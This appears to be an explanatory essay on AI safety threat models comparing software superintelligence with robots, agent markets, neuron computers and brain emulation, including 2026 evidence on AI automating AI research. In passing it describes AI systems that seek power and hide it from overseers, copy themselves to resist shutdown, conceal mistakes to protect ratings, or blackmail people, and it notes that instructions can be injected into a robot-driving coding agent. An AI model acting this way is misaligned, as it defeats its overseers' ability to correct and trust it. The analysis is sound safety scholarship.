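# Artificial agents other than software superintelligence as AI safety threat models

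## What counts as an artificial agent and as a threat model

AI safety studies how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Most of its long-range planning concerns one kind of system, a very capable general-purpose program running in a data centre. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives a well-known description of such a program in *The Adolescence of Technology*. His imagined model outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works at ten to a hundred times human speed, runs as millions of copies and has no body.

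Engineers are also building other things that perceive, decide and act. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) predicts that autonomous physical agents, including household robots, will soon be everywhere. Companies are releasing small software agents in large numbers. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) mentions that the business software firm Salesforce aimed for "one billion agents" by the end of 2025. In March 2026 the startup Cortical Labs opened a small data centre in Melbourne with 120 computers, each holding about 200,000 living human neurons on a silicon chip, according to Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells*.

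A program in a data centre, a fleet of household robots, a market of a million small agents and a rack of living neurons can all count as artificial agents, but safety planning focuses mostly on the first. The others may be less dangerous, or the field may have become used to the first early on and stayed with it. Telling these explanations apart requires defining some terms.

### Threat models

A threat model describes what could cause a harm, by what steps, and under what conditions. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) defines it as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. The best-explored example is the power-seeking model, in which a highly capable AI acquires power and uses it to disempower or kill humanity.

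In computer security, the term "threat model" suggests an attacker. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers "risk pathway modeling" because some AI risks involve no clear hostile actor. This objection is fair, and it applies most strongly to the less familiar agents. For example, a million trading programs could wreck a market without any of them, or anyone behind them, intending to. But most AI safety writers use "threat model" broadly, whether or not there is an attacker.

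In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, says a complete threat model contains a development model, which explains how people come to build the system, and a risk model, which explains how the system then leads to catastrophe. Many familiar stories have only one of the two. The classic "utility maximiser", an agent that always picks whatever scores highest on some fixed measure, has a clear risk model (it will seek power, resources and its own survival) but no development model. When Shah wrote, language models had an obvious development model but no worked-out risk model. Shah adds that both parts must concern the same system. It is easy to break this rule with robots, for example by combining a development model based on current warehouse machines with a risk model based on a film.

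Threat models also differ in how they handle an unknown future. Bales distinguishes between arguing that claims about the future are plausible and assuming those claims to work out what follows, and takes the second, conditional approach. Bales assumes that power stays spread among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for humans to respond, and that nobody builds an agent with limitless, insatiable goals, then asks whether disinformation, cyberattacks, inequality and other harms could worsen one another until they add up to a catastrophe. Bales compares this with NASA's practice of studying mission failures that are plausible enough to need attention, without claiming they will happen. Amodei does some of both, offering reasons to expect powerful AI within a few years, mainly the steady gains from scaling up models, and then supposing that a "country of geniuses" has appeared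 and working out the dangers.

One can also condition on the outcome. In *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), members of DeepMind's AGI safety team supposed that misaligned AI had caused an existential catastrophe and asked which route was most likely. They noted that the answer does not depend on how probable such a catastrophe is.

These differences matter for any comparison between agents, because a frightening conditional model can still describe a small risk. Over a given period, roughly:

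P(catastrophe from an agent) = P(someone builds it) × P(catastrophe, given that someone builds it)

To use invented numbers, an agent with a 1% chance of existing within the period and a 50% chance of causing catastrophe if it exists contributes a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. An agent with an 80% chance of existing and a 5% chance of causing catastrophe if it exists contributes 4%, which is eight times as much. Advocates of exotic agents tend to describe the catastrophe an agent could cause if it existed, while sceptics tend to reply about whether it will exist.

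### Agents, superintelligence and misalignment

An artificial agent is a constructed system that perceives, chooses among actions and pursues outcomes with some independence. No definition is generally accepted, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) acknowledges, and that paper uses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's.

Older definitions were very broad. The earliest of the seven in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, counts as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. In the same year, Wooldridge and Jennings described an agent as a hardware "or (more usually) software-based" computer system, a phrase that *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) reproduces. In 2024, Masterman and colleagues defined AI agents as "language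 model-powered entities". That suits a survey of current products, but as a general definition it would exclude, before any evidence was considered, a rack of neurons and any robot that doesn't run on a language model.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition covers systems that can pursue goals in several domains with little outside control, through actions of growing complexity and consequence. It doesn't require humanlike beliefs or desires. They grade agents on four scales: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. On this approach agency comes in degrees, so knowing that two systems are both agents doesn't help much in judging whether they deserve similar concern.

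Software superintelligence means a program, run on ordinary digital hardware, that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. The weaker and more common term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter) defines as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The review uses Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition doesn't depend on what the agent is made of, so it applies to people and would apply to a sufficiently capable robot or network. The "software" in "software superintelligence" is therefore a prediction about where such intelligence will first appear, and it could be wrong.

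The prediction shapes practical planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, covers only foundation models (large models trained on broad data) that learn by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors. It addresses systems that match or beat the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves novel risks from superintelligence for later work.

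Misalignment means that an agent pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Shah and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and they distinguish it from misuse, mistakes and structural risks. If a household robot's owner orders it to hurt a visitor, that is misuse. If the robot hands a child a hot pan without knowing the pan is hot, that is a mistake. If it hides broken crockery because it has learned to protect its ratings, that is misalignment. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many parties, so fixing a single system would not prevent the harm. An example is accidents that happen because every robot maker has cut back on supervision in response to its competitors doing the same.

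### Four properties that people run together

Describing artificial agents by four properties that vary separately is more useful than sorting them into "robots", "swarms" and "artificial brains". The properties are substrate (silicon or living tissue), body (none or robotic), number (one agent or many) and origin (trained, or copied from a brain).

| Agent | Substrate | Body | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
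| Program in a data centre | Silicon | None | One model, perhaps millions of copies | Trained |
| Fleet of household robots | Silicon | Robotic | Many, or one if a single program runs them all | Trained |
| Market of a million small agents | Silicon | None | Many | Trained |
| Rack of living neurons | Neurons on silicon chips | None | Many small cultures | Grown from stem cells, then trained |
| Brain emulation | Silicon | None or robotic | One or many copies | Copied from a brain |

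The last row adds brain emulation because none of the four opening examples comes from copying a brain. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's function from its measured structure. People easily confuse it with the rack of neurons, but Cortical Labs puts brain tissue on a chip without reproducing anybody's brain. An emulation would also share the practical advantages of other digital minds, such as easy copying, which a dish of cells lacks.

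Whether an agent has a body is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Amodei's program has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider where an agent's actions take effect, which may be in a simulation, in the world through human intermediaries, or directly on physical things. They rate efficacy from 0 to 5, and an agent with only constrained powers in a physical environment scores 3, the same as an agent with intermediate powers that must work through people. They offer the scores as rough heuristics, but it is reasonable to think that direct physical access can make an agent with modest powers matter more.

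A software agent can also act physically by controlling a robot. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tests a general coding agent that drives a robot with the same tools it uses for programming, including web access, a command line and a file system. A series of commands that each look harmless can then add up to a harmful act, and an outsider can sneak instructions to the agent through channels that an ordinary robot controller doesn't have. This makes the risk hard to classify as a robot risk or a software risk.

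The hardest part of defining an artificial agent is deciding how many there are. Everitt and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that copying an AI and running the copies in parallel undermines the idea of a single agent interacting with the world. Amodei's million copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate, so it is unclear whether they are one agent. For safety purposes, it helps to count the decision-makers that can fail independently. A thousand robots run by one program count as one decision-maker in this sense, and a single flaw can show up in all of them at once (a correlated failure). Robots running unrelated programs would seldom fail together, but they could interact in ways no designer had tested. Chin accordingly matches multi-agent risks with their own measures, such as mapping the interactions between agents. Some collectives are organised enough that philosophers treat them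 as group agents with their own goals, which complicates the count further.

### Five tests

To ask whether an agent deserves the standing that software superintelligence now has, one needs the same questions for each candidate:

1. How likely is someone to build it soon?
2. How bad is the worst outcome?
3. Can people reverse the harm?
4. Do safeguards designed for software still work on it?
5. Does the danger remain once developers have made software superintelligence safe?

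The first three have a precedent in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which set out how the company decides which AI capabilities to track most closely. To qualify, a capability had to create a risk that was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021) and either immediate in its harm or impossible to remedy. These criteria may change, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company is revising the framework. Measurability is a poor test for comparing kinds of agent because it favours systems that a laboratory already has and can examine, which would bias the comparison towards software from the start.

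The candidates differ widely on the first test. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030, so they favour safety methods that fit today's training process. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) describes neuron-based computers as "years or decades away from challenging mainstream technology".

The result of the second test depends on the threshold of harm used, because an agent might easily meet the lowest threshold but have no credible way to reach the highest. OpenAI called harm severe if it meant death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Chin reserves "catastrophic" for something like several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order, and "existential" for threats to humanity's long-term potential.

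The third test only partly separates physical agents from software. Nobody can reset a kitchen or a person the way one resets a simulation, but harm from software can be just as permanent. Everitt and colleagues describe an AI that starts copies of itself on other machines, so that shutting down the original leaves the copies running.

The fourth test concerns the protections that companies use now. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release. Some of these should carry over to a robot, because its controller is usually software too. Sandboxes are harder to carry over, because a robot has to operate in the physical world to do tasks such as washing dishes.

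The fifth test, whether the danger would remain if software superintelligence were safe, probably matters most. If the danger from household robots is that a misaligned superintelligence would seize control of them, it disappears when the superintelligence is safe, and the robots are just part of the software threat model. Structural risks are different, because Shah and colleagues define them as harms that changing one system's alignment would not have prevented. Bales likewise assumes from the outset that there are no insatiable agents and still finds a path to catastrophe, but claims only that it is plausible. A safe superintelligence might help people deal with the other agents, so a danger that passes the fifth test could turn out much smaller in practice, though it could also arrive before that help does.

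### Central and neglected

A central threat model is one that a field uses by default to choose its research, tests and safeguards. The DeepMind team's "consensus threat model" in *Clarifying AI X-risk* is a good example. In this model, developers scale up foundation models and fine-tune them on human feedback. A system emerges that plans towards a goal nobody intended, seeks power and hides this from its overseers. The team also sorted published threat models by cause and path in a table, using question marks under catastrophes caused by the interaction of many systems to show potential gaps in the literature.

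A gap like that is a sign of neglect. To call a threat model neglected is to say that it gets less attention than its risk warrants, which is a weaker claim than saying it should be central. A large literature also doesn't settle whether a subject is neglected. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems with bodies, draws on more than 500 works and still concludes that the subject is "in its infancy".

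OpenAI's framework had Tracked Categories, which triggered tests and safeguards, and Research Categories, for capabilities that might cause severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria for tracking. The Research Categories included an AI's ability to survive and replicate on its own, so its absence from the Tracked Categories does not suggest that OpenAI considered the risk trivial. Developers can also leave a risk out of a plan because they have little power over it. Shah and colleagues put structural risks out of scope partly because these often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer cannot supply alone.

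The two claims therefore need different evidence. Robots or agent markets are neglected if they pose a serious risk and too few people are working on it, and more funding would be a reasonable response. One of them should be central only if a field that planned well around software superintelligence would still be unprepared for a danger of comparable size.

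## Why software became the default case

Much of the case for planning around software superintelligence comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It is easiest to assess as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Digital minds can run faster than brains and on more hardware, and people can copy and edit them.
2. Digital minds can help to improve their successors.
3. Software is likely to reach superintelligence before anything else does.
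4. Work on the other paths tends to feed into software.
5. Therefore, software superintelligence should anchor safety planning.

The premises are claims about technology, and some of them can now be checked against evidence that did not exist in 2014. Drawing a conclusion from them about where people should put their effort requires a further assumption, such as that the first superintelligence would be the largest danger or would leave the least time to fix mistakes.

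### Bostrom's five paths

Bostrom's early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* allows that a superintelligence might be a digital computer, a network of computers or "cultured cortical tissue". He came to favor software by comparing the possible routes to superintelligence.

The book considers five, which an online reading group summarised in 2014 in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* and *SRG 4*.

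The artificial intelligence path is to build a program that thinks without closely copying a brain. Bostrom expected learning, concept formation and handling uncertainty to be central to such a program. It might begin as a "seed AI", a modest program that can improve its own design. Evolution shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but rerunning evolution on a computer seemed to require more computing power than would be available for at least a century.

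Whole brain emulation requires the technology to scan a brain in enough detail, translate the scans into a model, and run the model on sufficient hardware. Bostrom thought steady progress could achieve all three, very roughly by the middle of the century.

Biological enhancement would make people smarter, mainly through genetics. In iterated embryo selection, for example, scientists would carry out many rounds of selection within a single human generation. This might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

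Brain-computer interfaces are the least promising alternative. Implants carry serious health risks, and they would have to improve on eyes, ears and speech, which already move information in and out of the brain quite well. The brain probably has other bottlenecks too. Copying knowledge directly from one brain to another also looks infeasible, because each brain represents concepts differently.

Networks and organisations are the last path. Better communication, incentives and institutions make groups of people more capable, and the internet as a whole might eventually count as superintelligent.

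*A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* sorts these routes by how close they can get to superintelligence. Artificial intelligence and brain emulation can reach it in full, biological enhancement may reach a weak form of it, and brain-computer interfaces probably won't reach it. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's 2015 review of the book, reports that Bostrom defends AI as the most plausible route. The main reason, which Bostrom gave in a 2014 article for The Conversation, is that the limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of a biological cortex "however far enhanced".

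Bostrom was much less sure which path would finish first, and wrote in the same article that nobody knows. Five years earlier, a short essay also called *Superintelligence* (2009) had suggested that brain-inspired approaches were more certain to succeed eventually, since researchers could reverse-engineer the one system already known to work, though a less natural approach might succeed sooner. Specialists disagreed too. When Bostrom and Müller asked researchers which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, letting them pick several, 46% of those who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence chose brain emulation, compared with 0% of respondents from the 100 most cited AI authors. So the claim that software will come first was the weakest premise when Bostrom wrote, though it now seems almost too obvious to state.

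### The advantages of being digital

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes Bostrom's list of the advantages digital minds would have over biological ones. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor of the time ran at about 2 billion cycles a second, 10 million times as fast. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less, whereas processors can communicate optically at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second. Faster signals allow a larger mind. If any two parts must exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a brain can fill only about 0.11 cubic metres, but an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet.

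The ratio of 10 million does not mean that a digital mind would think 10 million times faster, because one processor cycle accomplishes very little and the brain makes up for its slow parts by running billions of them at once. Bostrom accepted that the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of computers. Estimates of the brain's computing power are also very loose. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, cites one estimate of 10^14 operations per second and another of 10^17, a thousandfold difference. The fastest supercomputer of November 2012 fell between them. Amodei's figure of ten to a hundred times human speed is also a guess, but it is more useful for planning because it describes the speed of thinking rather than clock rates.

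The software advantages probably matter more. A copy of a program starts with everything the original had learned, whereas a human newborn inherits none of its parents' knowledge. Programmers can change one part of a digital mind, see what happens and undo the change, which is hard to do with a living brain. Copies could synchronise their memories to share what each learned in the previous hour, provided that they store knowledge in a standard format, which Bostrom noted first-generation brain emulations would lack. A group of copies with a common goal would also avoid many of the quarrels that slow down human organisations, though their uniformity would put them at risk of all failing in the same way.

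These advantages depend on being able to separate a mind from its hardware, which silicon alone does not guarantee. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explains that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing, but in return can run exactly the same model on physically different machines. This makes the model "immortal", because it outlives any particular computer. Hinton contrasts this with low-power analogue hardware, on which a model would learn to exploit the quirks of its individual device, as a brain does. A mind on such hardware would be artificial and might be very efficient, but nobody could simply copy it onto another device.

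### Methods that people can extend

The idea that machines might improve their successors goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than humans at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers formalized this argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes three levels: human-level AI; "AI+", which exceeds the most intelligent human; and "AI++", which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

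To get from human level to AI+, people need what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible. Chalmers notes that getting better at it would not produce much smarter children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because past a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same brain. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible, because researchers can improve the algorithm or run the process for longer.

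This is a reason to rank AI above emulation that doesn't depend on neuron speeds. People could copy and speed up an emulated researcher, and those emulations might discover how to build something smarter, but they would have to use a method other than emulation. Chalmers expects enhanced biological brains to run into limits too, so he treats them as a first stage at best.

The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on a stronger assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level, one possible threshold for superintelligence, after 49 generations. Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, where a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. In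 that case, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

Critics have given several reasons to expect something closer to the second case. Bostrom models the rate of improvement as optimisation power (the effort going into it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard improvement is), so growth takes off once the AI supplies most of the effort. According to Brundage, the researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending on a technology is strongly related to its later rate of progress. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suggested that AI might hit a wall of complexity and end up about as smart as humans, only with faster access to more knowledge. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many useful mental modules with no single place to improve it, so one project could hardly get far ahead of the rest of the world. Unlike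 Bengio's point, Hanson's is only an argument against a single system dominating, and software would still be the likely route.

Sotala and Yampolskiy separate three ways AI could become powerful quickly. In a hardware overhang, the software arrives after there is already enough cheap computing power to run thousands or millions of copies. In a speed explosion, machines design faster hardware, which lets them design the next generation sooner. In an intelligence explosion, each system designs a smarter one. Only an intelligence explosion requires Chalmers's proportionality thesis in full. A hardware overhang requires only a human-level program and many computers, so it is the easiest to examine with numbers.

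### A thousand copies of one researcher

If a program does research as well as one human, and a company runs 1,000 copies of it at ten times human speed, the copies do 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 researcher-years of work in a year.

That figure assumes that the copies never wait for anything. Now take research in which a human spends half the year thinking and writing code and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. The program gets through six months of thinking in 0.6 months, but the experiments still take six months. A year's work therefore takes 6.6 months, and each copy completes about 1.8 researcher-years in a year instead of ten. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a share *w* of the work runs at a fixed speed and the rest runs *s* times faster, then

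overall speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

With *w* at one half, even infinitely fast thinking would only double a copy's output.

A copy could start another project while it waits for an experiment, but then equipment becomes the limit. If each researcher-year of work requires half a year of experiment time, and the company can run only 100 experiments at once, it can do at most 200 researcher-years of work a year, however many copies it has and however fast they think. In AI research, the copies also compete with the experiments for chips.

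The other weak point is that identical copies with identical information are likely to have the same ideas. If the 1,000 copies form 100 groups of ten, and each group's members all do the same work, the 10,000 researcher-years contain only 1,000 years of distinct work. If all 1,000 copies do the same work, the company gets only ten years of distinct work.

| Assumption | Distinct researcher-years per year |
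|---|---|
| No waiting and no duplication | 10,000 |
| Half the work is waiting for experiments | About 1,800 |
| Ten copies duplicate every piece of work | 1,000 |
| Both of the above | About 180 |
| Half the work is experiments, with room for only 100 at once | 200 |

These numbers are invented, and a company could improve on the pessimistic ones by giving its copies different instructions or buying more equipment. Even 180 extra researchers would be very valuable to most organisations. But the figures range from 10,000 down to 180 for the same program with the same abilities, so a forecast that considers only ability and copying could be wrong by a factor of more than 50.

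Human decisions can also limit the speed of development. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that this could create a false sense of security. Halving the human share of the work at most doubles the speed, which looks manageable. Cutting it from 50% to 1% could multiply the speed by 50 if the automated part takes almost no time. They give a figure of ninety-nine times, which is closer to the gain over a project with no automation. On this view, a modest speedup so far is weak evidence that later speedups will also be modest.

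### AI systems that work on AI

By 2026, AI companies were measuring how much their systems contribute to AI research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude, the company's own model, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (also reported in Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Humans supervised the work. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the trend is probably more trustworthy than the exact number.

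Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave examples of such work. In one recurring test, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In a more open-ended project, a team of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 in computing. They proposed their own hypotheses and shared findings with one another. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

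Choosing what to work on is still the weaker skill. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive route and asked models what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This comparison favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the human's choice was strong, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

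The effect of all this on the speed of progress is harder to estimate. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this overstates the real gain. It also found that human review of the extra code had become a bottleneck, much as Amdahl's law predicts. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that the new code was as good as the old. Kwa presents this as a personal view that some colleagues disagree with.

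The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central judgement.

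Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But a doubling at one company over a short period can't establish whether gains compound, and Chalmers's example shows how much that matters. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible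 that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Google DeepMind's evidence pointed the other way in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that month, the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But at the end of November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

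These two statements are in tension, though they could both be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI assistance might be a major factor in keeping progress steady without accelerating it. Kavukcuoglu may also have used the term loosely, to mean any AI help in building the next model. The October report deserves more weight than an interview remark on the question of speed, because it draws on measurements. AI systems now help improve their successors, but it is still unclear whether this already makes progress faster and whether the gains will compound.

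### Is software arriving first?

The claim that software will reach superintelligence first depends on progress along the other paths as well as progress in software. For software, the most useful evidence comes from many kinds of work, not just AI research, because superintelligence has to be good at nearly everything.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had therefore risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Every project in the index can be done remotely at a computer, so the scores are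 little evidence of how well AI agents would do at nursing or plumbing.

The length of tasks that models can handle shows a similar trend. *When AI builds itself* cites METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that models complete about half the time, based on how long the tasks would take a human. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks.

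No rival path has produced comparable results. No brain emulation or neuron-based computer can complete a freelance project of any kind. An emulation breakthrough could change this, since researchers would get a whole working mind at once instead of building its abilities one by one, but the state of emulation research gives little reason to expect one soon. The evidence that software will come first is now much stronger than what Bostrom had in 2014.

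A high score for software agents is compatible with ability being spread across many systems, though people sometimes take it as a forecast that one agent will hold it all. Software would also arrive first if general intelligence came from many task-focused AI services, as in Eric Drexler's alternative, or from a large organisation made up mostly of programs, which Bostrom might have classed as a network.

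### Do the other paths lead to software?

Bostrom expected most of the five paths to end in machine superintelligence, even if they started elsewhere. Smarter humans would do better computer science, so biological enhancement would lead machines to overtake people sooner. Better organisations would speed up research on both AI and emulation. In the article for The Conversation, Bostrom also predicted that attempts at brain emulation would probably produce "neuromorphic AI" before anyone had even a crude emulation working. Neuromorphic AI programs borrow some principles from the brain without reproducing it.

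Anthropic expects that robotics might quickly follow if AI systems learn to build their own successors. *Superintelligence 5*, another of the reading group's summaries, gives Bostrom's more general claim that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. If that is right, the form that arrives first would strongly influence what comes afterwards, which is a good reason to prepare for that form.

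But a path can lead to software and still be dangerous along the way. If a network of firms and trading programs became powerful enough to cause a catastrophe ten years before it produced a superintelligent program, it would be dangerous throughout those ten years. Bostrom himself thought the choice of route might matter a lot even when the final capabilities are similar. The fact that these paths lead to software is a reason to prepare for it, but doesn't make the intermediate stages safe to ignore.

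### From a prediction to a priority

The usual way to get from these premises to the conclusion is a worst-case argument, which Sotala and Yampolskiy attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. According to this argument, planners should assume a "hard takeoff", in which an AI gains control of the world within a few years or less, because that leaves the least time to prepare and correct errors. Software is the obvious candidate for a hard takeoff because it can be copied in minutes, while a human generation takes decades.

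They also reply that a slow takeoff could be just as bad, because it would allow many competing systems, and those least burdened by concern for human values might win. Planning for the fastest case would not necessarily prepare anyone for this competition. Elsewhere they compare AI risk with asteroid impacts, which people consider worth studying even though the chance of one that threatens civilisation in the next century is probably below 0.1%. That is a good argument for working on a danger, but it would apply to several kinds of agent and doesn't show which should be the default.

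The argument has another gap, because Bostrom ranked only routes to superintelligence. A robot with ordinary abilities isn't on any of those routes, so the ranking is irrelevant to how much harm such robots could do. The argument supports planning around software only if most of the danger comes from superintelligence.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan challenge the conclusion on different grounds in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended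 ones. They want institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Several of the 2026 findings fit this view. METR's estimate of doubled progress applies to well-defined tasks, and Claude is much better at optimising code than at improving on a researcher's good decisions. Anthropic concedes part of the point, noting that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. If institutions set the pace, people will have longer to respond, and plans should give courts, regulators and companies more weight than they would if built around one program.

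The objection is most convincing for effects that depend on adoption, such as changes to medicine or employment. It applies less to AI research, which happens inside a few companies that adopt new models immediately and have strong incentives to remove their own bottlenecks. A misaligned system also wouldn't need approval from hospitals or ministries before it acted. It would still need some way to affect the world outside its data centre, but slow institutions would hold it back only to the extent that it had to act through them.

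## Whether software needs a body to cause a catastrophe

The case for planning around software assumes that a program in a data centre can do catastrophic damage. If the program can get all the physical help it needs without robots, they are just another tool it might use. Otherwise, the worst outcomes depend on the spread of capable robots, which safety planners should monitor as closely as the models.

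In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI with internet access can do anything a remote worker or hacker can do, and can pay, trick, blackmail or ask people to do what it can't. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. An AI could also get a body by taking over robots, and companies might put it in charge of whole fleets on their own initiative. They also find it plausible that a superintelligence would need no robots, only a couple of helpers with access to a laboratory.

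The technology investor Elad Gil thinks physical capacity matters much more. He accepts that software could shut down a power grid, contribute to a pandemic, or amass money and manipulate society, and that many people could die. But he thinks humanity would survive, because in the worst case people could switch off every data centre and computer and start again. In his view, a threat to the whole species would require a breakthrough in advanced robotics, and possibly another in AI that writes and evolves its own successors. Without robots, an AI that killed everyone would lose the people it depends on.

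Switching off every computer would be much harder than Gil implies. Hospitals, banks and food distribution run on computers, and governments would have to agree, while they still had the power to act, that the danger justified the damage from a shutdown.

### Three claims that the debate confuses

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three claims as one:

- Software can cause mass harm without robots.
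- Software can seize power without robots.
- Software can survive without people.

Hardly anyone disputes that software can cause mass harm, and Gil's own examples show that it can. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, by the funder Coefficient Giving, observes that AI currently causes physical harm mostly through humans. In several cases, people have come to believe that a chatbot was sentient and tried to do what they thought it wanted.

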